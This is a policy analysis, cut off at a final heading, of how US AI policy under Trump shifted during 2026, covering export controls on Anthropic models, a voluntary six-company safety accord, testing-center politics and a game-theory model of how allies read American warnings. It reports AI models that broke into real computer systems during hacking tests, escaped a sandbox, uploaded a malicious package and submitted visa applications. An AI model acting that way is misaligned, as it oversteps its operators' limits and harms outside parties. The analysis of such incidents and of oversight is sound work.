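Some executives now complained, even though donors from their industry had backed Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. One, speaking anonymously, described "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents Anthropic and Amazon, publicly asked for a formal process. Others were afraid to ask in case the White House retaliated with export controls.

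These companies wanted to sell their products, so their complaints are less useful evidence than the views of two former officials from opposing administrations. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at Biden's Commerce Department, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based." He blamed the administration for dismissing the risks earlier and therefore not hiring people to assess them. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, considered the government's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought it was probably overreacting.

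Lutnick relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, but reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and it came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's count, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for research. It made these promises just after the government had kept its best product off the market for 18 days, though it might have made some of them anyway, since it had worked with federal testers for nearly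 two years.

The episode gave other governments reasons both to believe and to doubt that Washington's fears were real. The administration wants American AI to dominate the world, so its decision to pull an American model from the world market suggests that at least some officials were truly worried. But Washington never showed the public what it had been afraid of, and the history between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave outsiders another explanation. Allied organizations that had been using the models for cyber defense lost access without warning. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interpreted this as a message to the world not to build its future on American AI.

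### The testing center loses its director

Chris Fall resigned as director of the testing center on July 20, three months after taking the job. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026) but gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST director only that June, took over as acting head. The resignation left the center without a permanent leader as the framework's August 1 deadline approached, but it doesn't by itself show that the administration was losing interest in testing.

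A legislator from each party also asked why the center was publishing less just as the government was taking a greater interest in testing. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been directed to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. Budd (2026) noted that these reports came shortly after Trump's order. Khanna complained in his August letter that the center no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

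### Models that broke into outside systems

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes them. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but it judged the behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

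The incidents were closer to loss of control than to the misuse that Bessent and Powell had warned the banks about. Nobody had set out to attack these systems, although a human mistake had given the models access.

The administration finished its testing framework in August, but not in response to these cases. Trump had set the deadline in June, and it fell two days after Anthropic's first disclosure. The framework's classified benchmark was meant to measure how well a model can hack, not whether it will stay within the limits its operators intended. The June order's instructions to prosecutors don't fit these cases well either, since they are aimed at people who use AI to break into computers. Here the models broke in while their developers thought they were running a test.

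## What did Trump say and sign between September and December 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. OpenAI reported in July that its models had escaped a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and calling for independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

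Trump replied on September 14 in a post on his platform, Truth Social, the Associated Press reported. He called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said the only safeguard needed was a "high IQ" president. He also claimed that his administration already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei.

Trump was denying only the most extreme form of loss of control, so he did not strictly contradict Bessent's spring warnings about hacking. His threat to the companies was more believable than most presidential posts because it came three months after the export controls on Anthropic's models. Companies could tell from the post that they might be punished, but not for what.

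Trump took the same position before the UN General Assembly on September 22, days before he was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping. He said the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also mocked warnings about AI, saying that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". He said he would not "stifle growth" of something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) that Trump also said the United States would watch AI closely through the Justice Department and, in the agency's paraphrase, keep its lead "safely and responsibly".

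The rejection of international control was consistent with the administration's July 2025 action plan, which had complained about AI efforts at the UN. But foreign diplomats had not before heard an American president ridicule the danger from the UN podium. He did so on the same day that Secretary-General António Guterres warned of AI agents "going rogue". The next day, the same diplomats could hear the danger taken seriously by Altman and Amodei, the heads of two American companies building the technology, who were due to brief the Security Council. France had organized that session on malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of advanced models.

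### The White House Accord

A week after the UN speech, on September 29, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and signed two documents. One was the executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump cited the technology's growing abilities and its "limitless opportunities". As Giella reported, the order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name did not change what any law covers. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

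The other document was the White House Accord, which has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Amodei, Huang and Musk signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk signed for xAI, though the White House has since listed his company as SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let the federal testing center examine its models.

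The companies committed themselves to "four layers of controls and audits", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The bottom layer is internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and after release, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It is also to ensure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.

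That last commitment goes beyond the hacking test in Trump's June order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected its wording to the incidents Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. So fifteen days after calling the existential threat a hoax, Trump signed a document that treats a mild form of loss of control as a practical problem.

The other three layers are there to check the controls:

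- **An internal team** makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

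Large companies already check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and a board committee. But the law requires publicly traded companies to have their accounts audited, and their executives can go to prison for falsifying them. The accord includes no penalty for companies that break it and doesn't assign anyone to enforce it. Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

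It has other gaps. The auditor is to judge whether a company's controls work "as intended", but the company decides what that means, so weak controls could pass. The auditor's reports go to the board, and the published wording doesn't commit the companies to showing them to any government, US or foreign. It also gives nobody the power to delay a release. It includes nothing about slowing down, although Amodei, Altman and Musk, whose companies signed the pact, had all supported a slower pace two weeks earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the pact's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

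Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, which would leave companies bound only by their own promises. He also compared the accord to "a constitution". The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no date or condition for doing so.

Companies still have a reason to comply, because Trump has just reminded them of his powers over them. But he can use those powers for any reason, so companies may take more care to please him than to meet the accord's terms.

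The signers and their critics disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who had reportedly warned Trump about voluntary testing in May, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, internal warnings had already failed at one or more of the companies that signed. The accord's outside auditors and board committees might help, provided that they hear such warnings and the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

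### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out what the government itself should do about AI. It had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which drew on The Wall Street Journal. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Trump also made him his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI.

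The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days from that date, which makes the report due in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

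The last of these subjects is close to loss of control, which the June order left out and Trump had ridiculed at the UN three weeks before. Its inclusion in the study is some evidence that officials were taking the subject more seriously than the president's speeches suggested. The evidence is weak because a study does not commit the government to act, and the panel may conclude that the risk is small.

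### Who the testing center answers to

While the task force was starting work, the White House was tightening its control of the federal testing center. On October 12, The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

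The informal reporting line the Associated Press described in November was looser than this. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, so it is unclear whether the October plan went ahead in full.

The White House may also have become involved months before reports in October and November made its role public. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been in April, the month of the Mythos announcement. On this account, the White House's involvement began when the administration turned toward testing in the spring.

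Critics quoted by ABC News feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither report describes anyone changing a result. But an ally deciding whether to rely on an American safety test would want to know that the testers could report bad news about an American company, and the new arrangement makes that harder to show. The White House's short-lived request to withhold new models from British testers gave allies another reason for doubt.

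### Guardrails and "robust regulation"

Trump sounded more open to safeguards in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that Trump told foreign leaders AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, and then said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

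The two November remarks are compatible if Trump thinks of guardrails as something companies build for themselves and regulation as something governments impose. The accord fits that reading. But a foreign official would have to infer this, and one who had heard only the remark about guardrails might reasonably have expected American support for some shared rules. The bigger change since September was in how Trump described the danger. He had first called it a "hoax", but now spoke of "bad elements" that needed managing, and he did so in front of other leaders, when he had little to gain from it at home.

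Trump also faced pressure at home. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) described a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers against the administration's hands-off approach. A foreign ministry could therefore attribute the softer language to American politics and expect it to last only as long as the backlash.

### Prosecutors and deadlines

Trump's UN remark about the Justice Department got less attention than the "globalist scheme" remark, but officials acted on it. By early November the department had its own AI task force, separate from Clayton's. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

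On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. These programs are the internal systems that companies use to prevent and catch lawbreaking. The department wrote in the guidance that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would "investigate and prosecute" misconduct.

The memo also cites the White House Accord on the need for rigorous internal controls, which gives the accord a little of the legal weight it had lacked. A company under investigation might now have to explain to prosecutors why it broke its promises to Trump. But that matters only once prosecutors suspect a crime under existing law, and it is far from clear that they would see one in the summer's accidental break-ins.

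The same day, officials from the Super Intelligence Force met the six signers of the accord and agreed on dates for their commitments, which the September text had not included. Semafor reported the dates first, and the White House posted them on X that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer of the accord | What each company is to do | By |
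|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

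The dates make the accord easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap by New Year's Day, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether its internal standards exist or are any good. The commitments remain voluntary, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the date of the board meeting. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They are also due to be hired a month before the companies need to have minimum standards to audit against.

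Some of this may require little new work. Anthropic and OpenAI already employed safety staff, and a company could meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract. The harder test will be whether a company delays or changes a model because an auditor finds a problem. The current schedule sets no deadline for such a finding.

Trump made his "too super" remark on December 4 while explaining why he prefers the name "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he went straight on to call the new name "a much more accurate term". The companies had agreed to these deadlines the day before, but the context gives little reason to connect the two. Foreign officials would learn more about what he thinks of the danger from what his task force does if a company misses a deadline.

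## Did policy itself swing, or mainly the rhetoric?

Press accounts often describe Trump's AI policy as changing abruptly, but they mix speeches, orders and export letters, which did not all shift together. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article from August, describes an administration that had "veered wildly" in response to Mythos. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), from June, describes an industry "reeling" after betting on a hands-off president.

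The table covers seven parts of American policy over two years. The first column shows what Trump inherited, except in the last row, which gives only his own words.

| | January 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Late September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes on frontier safety | None | None | None | None | None |
| Executive orders | Developers must report to the government | No duties on developers; pressure on state AI laws | Voluntary tests of hacking ability added | Same | Same |
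| Testing center | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing; told to oppose foreign rules | Tests more companies' models | Same, under an acting director | Same, reporting informally to the White House |
| Agreements with companies | Testing, two developers | Same two | Five developers | Five, plus the six-company accord | Same, with dates for the accord |
| Export controls | New Biden rule on chips and model weights | Biden rule gone; some chip sales to China stopped, then allowed | Licenses required for two Anthropic models | Anthropic controls gone | Licenses for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely |
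| International talks | Promote AI safety, even with competitors | Oppose burdensome rules | Reject global governance | Same | Same, plus an incident channel with China |
| Presidential statements | "Global AI dominance" | A "race with adversaries" | "There should be regulations" (spring) | Existential threat a "hoax" | Guardrails yes, "robust regulation" no |

### What moved and what stayed put

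Congress did not change direction. It passed no law on the safety of frontier models and did not stop the states from passing their own. In 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the attempt failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, withdrew her support, according to NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws without creating a new regulator (summarized in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026)). By September, Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) called agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year".

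The American position in international talks has changed only once, in early 2025. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Before a G20 meeting in September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new AI regulators. A government can oppose international rules and still want a practical arrangement like the incident channel, through which Washington and Beijing have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

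Agreements with companies kept expanding to include more companies and more commitments. The testing center kept testing under three different names and became more closely tied to the White House. Trump's executive orders reversed course only in part. He abolished a reporting requirement in January 2025 and introduced voluntary testing in June 2026, but he never restored the requirement.

Only export controls and presidential statements reversed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China one of the last AI chips it was still allowed to sell there. Trump allowed the sales again in July, after meeting Huang, provided that the government got a share of the revenue. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, this time for data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies,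 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Trump's statements changed just as quickly. In late September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but he signed the accord days later. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his September position with Xi Jinping's.

The lack of an AI safety law helps explain the export controls. Without one, the White House had to use export law against Anthropic, as Garekar (2026) points out in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Officials who wanted to act quickly used controls that a cabinet secretary could impose and lift by letter.

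The rhetoric swung much further than the written rules did. Apart from Anthropic's 18 days, no frontier developer has had a binding federal safety duty specific to AI since Trump's first day. But practice may have changed more than the table shows. In August officials called in executives from the largest developers and told them the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons, break into classified systems or reach the networks that control nuclear weapons. That list is longer than the June order's, and the reviews don't sound entirely voluntary. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October they had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

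### Did officials learn of new dangers?

Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change in spring 2026 to one model, Mythos. A legal commentary on Mondaq names both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models that changed the administration's mind. If they are right, each new measure should follow the discovery of a danger, address that danger, and cover every model that poses it.

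The spring measures pass the first two tests, since they followed Mythos closely and dealt with hacking. They do worse on the third because the government's review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. David Sacks himself had warned in May that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and an executive briefed on the policy told The New York Times that the exemption made no sense. Washington can hardly make Chinese developers submit models before release, but that would not explain why it exempts American open models.

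The summer is harder to explain this way. The models' break-ins gave officials evidence of a different danger, and Trump responded with the "hoax" post. The Times had already noted in August that he had shown no recent concern about AI agents escaping their confines.

There is decent evidence that parts of the government learned from events, but much less that the president did. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. Two weeks later, the accord included a promise to prevent unintended intrusions.

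### Did rival factions take turns?

White House reporters mostly attribute the shifts to infighting. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" among the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to industry. In May, White House officials described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary Emil Michael as "AI hawks" who wanted tight restrictions on models like Mythos to keep them from China, according to TechCentral.ie. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position and preferred that companies voluntarily give the government a first look. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, opposed most regulation.

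If this account is right, policy should change when people leave, arrive or reach the president by phone, and agencies should contradict one another. Much of that happened. In May Kevin Hassett suggested that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", and Wiles and Sacks quickly played it down. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) also reported that the testing center announced new testing agreements on a page it had to take down within days, and that nobody told its staff why. Fortune, citing press accounts, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump to object before he postponed the executive order later that month.

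The June dispute over Anthropic's models deepened another quarrel. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. By September, Commerce and Kratsios's science office were competing for influence while jointly hosting the G20 meeting, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). A White House spokesperson called this "fake news".

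But any faction's win is easy to overstate. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the June order "nearly identical" to the one Trump had shelved, while Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, wrote that Trump had "watered down" the plan. Both descriptions are fair, because the shorter review period was a small change to the text but the one Sacks and industry leaders had fought for.

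The factions are also less stable than the label "hawk" suggests. By October, Curi was listing Michael with Sacks among those wary of regulation that might slow developers down. Michael could consistently want to keep Mythos from China and keep new rules off American companies, but then calling him a hawk does little to predict his position on the next question.

The infighting also began before the turn to testing. In January 2026, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was already calling it "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" in an interview quoted in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026). Something else must have tipped the balance in April, possibly Mythos or Sacks's departure. These came about two weeks apart, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more. Factional disputes better explain the delays and mixed messages than the direction policy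 took.

### Did voters push?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, according to pollsters on both the left and the right. Left-leaning Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, including 61% of Republicans. Right-leaning Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI. In a Harris poll covered in MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74% favored a bipartisan agency to regulate it. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t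 Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

Some commentators expected Trump's position on AI to hurt Republicans in the midterm elections on November 3. *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026) called it an "albatross" for his party. In one sign of strain, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a strong Trump supporter in a close race, had reversed himself and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits amid a dispute over data centers. In October, *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described the president's wish to unleash AI as "running into political reality".

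If voters were driving policy, Trump should have softened as the election approached and felt freer afterward. The accord, five weeks before the vote, and his rejection of "robust regulation" on November 19, two weeks after it, both fit that pattern. The "hoax" post does not, because it came seven weeks before the vote. The economist Krugman (2026), in *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?*, called this a "wildly unpopular position" and found it puzzling for that reason. The accord's deadlines don't fit either, because they came a month after the election, when the pressure should have eased.

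The polls also moved too little to explain much. Navigator Research had found 60% support for more regulation in December 2025, the month Trump signed his order against state AI laws. If he could ignore that majority then, a six-point increase could not have forced him to act in 2026. The polls don't show that many people would change their vote over AI, which ranked behind inflation and the economy in Navigator's survey. On the other side, Sacks had backed a midterm campaign of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favored tougher rules. Public opinion probably affected how Trump talked about AI in the fall, but it is a poor explanation for the spring.

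### Was oversight a weapon against Anthropic?

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The New York Times that the administration was loosening export controls on China while its first use of them on AI models was "to blast an American company". The suspicion is that officials used safety and security powers to punish Anthropic for defying the Pentagon, or to get concessions from it. If so, we would expect the harshest measures to fall on Anthropic and not on rivals with similar models.

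In mid-July the Air Force gave major contractors until September 1 to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems, but within a month it told them to "stand by". When asked in May how Anthropic could return to favor, Michael replied, "not at the Department of War", the administration's name for the Pentagon. Michael is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and is in charge of building the system for companies to report incidents to the government. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

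Other agencies treated Anthropic differently. The National Security Agency kept using Mythos, and its senior officials argued that losing it would make flaws in the Pentagon's own systems far harder to detect. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate when they met in April. OpenAI also had to restrict a new model in June, and all six companies signed the same accord. Wiles wrote in May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" on AI and cybersecurity (Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026)), but that was five weeks before the controls on Anthropic. Hostility toward Anthropic may explain why those controls were so severe, but it can't explain why the government began testing other companies' models.

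### The administration's defense

The administration has a better case for its consistency than its critics usually allow. It has sought US leadership in AI throughout and added safeguards where specific dangers appeared. Nine months before Mythos, its action plan had already recommended testing frontier models, so the spring shift carried out an existing plan. In the June order, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation" while acknowledging "new national security considerations" (Federal Register). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists that order alongside investment deals and military contracts as parts of a single record.

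An outside audit gives this some support. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan. By late August the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Another nine were in progress, and the auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. The results included the testing center's published evaluations of Chinese models, one of them done jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

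Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, also opposes fixed rules on principle. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can replace much of government oversight, because they carry serious consequences under securities law. That is plausible for a company with public shareholders, which could face a fraud case if it hid an auditor's negative findings from them.

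Critics reply that the administration has not consistently put leadership first. Trump let Nvidia resume sales that officials had called a security threat, which is hard to explain if staying ahead of China is the constant aim. McGuire called the administration's record on export controls "incoherent", but the Wilson Center's audit found no major revisions to the Biden-era controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The two assessments may cover different controls, since Trump dropped Biden's last chip rule but left older ones in place.

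Critics also object to the administration's secrecy. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration says it acts on specific dangers, but without the framework the public can't tell which dangers it means or what threshold it applies. At the G20 meeting that month, American officials presented their approach as a model for other countries, though those countries couldn't read the framework either.

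On the evidence so far, the defense explains most of the entries in the table: the refusal of international rules, the voluntary agreements and the narrow June order. It does not explain the export controls or Trump's September dismissal of the danger, and foreign governments were most likely to notice those two.

### What other governments would learn

The reason for the policy shifts matters abroad because it affects how allies should interpret a sudden American restriction. If US officials change policy because they have learned something, the restriction is evidence that they have seen a new danger, and allies have reason to ask what it is. If policy changes when one faction beats another, the restriction mostly shows which faction is winning, and allies have reason to find out who sponsored it and how secure that person's position is.

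A policy that follows voters is easier to anticipate, since anyone can read the polls, but other governments would not expect it to outlast the public mood. Using oversight as leverage would do the most damage to the credibility of American warnings. If the US warned foreign officials that a company's model was dangerous, they would have to wonder whether the company had merely offended someone in the administration.

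Other governments can check whether Washington treats similar models alike and explains its decisions, even though they can't observe its motives. Washington did neither very well with the June controls on Anthropic, so an official in London or Tokyo who believed it had acted on real evidence would have had trouble proving that to a skeptical colleague.

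## How should reversals change what another government believes and does?

When Washington changes course on AI, a foreign ministry has to judge whether advanced AI is as dangerous as American officials sometimes say, and whether an American promise will still hold when it matters. In economists' and political scientists' models of these problems, a reversal usually makes a promise less credible. Its effect on the credibility of a warning depends on why the government changed its mind and on what the ministry can find out for itself.

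### Words that cost nothing

Most official warnings about AI are cheap talk, but they can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed speaker who sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action that affects them both. It shows that the listener learns more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

Wolitzky (2024) explains two extreme cases to MIT students in *Cheap Talk*. The speaker can tell the truth and the listener can believe it if both sides want the same response to every situation, but talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Talk can also fail when both sides want the same thing. If the listener ignores everything the speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listener is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

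Most pairs of governments fall between these extremes. Suppose the danger from AI could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and an ally wants its response to match the danger. Washington knows the true level but dislikes regulation, so it wants the ally's response to be 0.1 lower. These numbers are illustrative, but the method is the one Wolitzky teaches, in which each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the ally's response and the response that side wants. If the ally took every figure Washington reported literally, Washington would understate the danger, the ally would learn to correct for this, and the exact figures would no longer be informative.

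Washington can still credibly send a coarser message, telling the ally only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The ally then responds at the middle of the range it is told, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If the true level is exactly 0.7, Washington would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. At every other level, the honest message brings the response closer to what Washington wants than a lie would.

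In this example the alarming message is the more precise one, because it covers only the range from 0.7 to 1. If the speaker wants a stronger response than the listener does, by 0.1, the dividing line moves to 0.3, and "high danger" could mean anything from 0.3 to 1. Once the responses the two sides want differ by at least 0.25 in either direction, the listener learns nothing from any message.

All this assumes that the listener knows which way the speaker leans, and Washington's reversals have made that harder to tell. The administration seemed to want more caution than its allies did when it pulled an American model off the market in June, but less when the president called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" in September. An ally that can't tell which way the administration leans doesn't know whether a warning means "above 0.7" or "above 0.3".

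### How far a warning should move belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much new evidence should change a belief. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for any real government.

Suppose a ministry initially sees a 0.3 chance that the danger is serious. It then hears a warning from a consistent government, one that warns with probability 0.9 when the danger is serious and 0.2 when it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be serious in 300, and the government would warn in 270 of them. It would give a false warning in 140 of the other 700. So 270 of the 410 warnings would be right, and after hearing one the ministry should raise its estimate to 0.66.

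Now suppose the government's policy is erratic. Infighting blocks some warnings it should give, while elections or a quarrel with a company prompt others that have little to do with the danger. It warns with probability 0.6 when the danger is serious and 0.5 when it is not. The same 1,000 situations now produce 180 true warnings and 350 false ones, so a warning raises the ministry's belief that the danger is serious only from 0.30 to 0.34.

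An erratic government's reassurances are also weak evidence. The ministry could lower its belief from 0.3 to 0.05 if the consistent government gave no warning, but should lower it only to 0.26 if the erratic one gave none. A ministry that has learned to discount American warnings should therefore also discount an American president's claim that there is nothing to worry about.

In practice the ministry does not know which kind of government it is facing and has to judge from the record. If it thinks the two kinds are equally likely, a warning will lift its belief to 0.48. Suppose an erratic government reverses itself in half of all years and a consistent one in a tenth. A reversal is then five times as likely under an erratic government. After seeing one, the ministry should put the chance that Washington is erratic at 0.83, and the next warning will lift its belief only to 0.38.

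The damage is much smaller if outsiders can see a good reason for the change. Suppose new evidence had appeared, and even a consistent government would have changed course with probability 0.4. Outsiders would then learn little from the reversal about whether this government is consistent, and the next warning would still raise their belief to 0.46. By this reasoning, the turn toward testing in spring 2026 should have done little damage to Washington's credibility, because it followed the Mythos announcement and outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. Trump's "hoax" post should have done more damage, because it came after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems, and this new evidence contradicted the post.

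### A warning against interest

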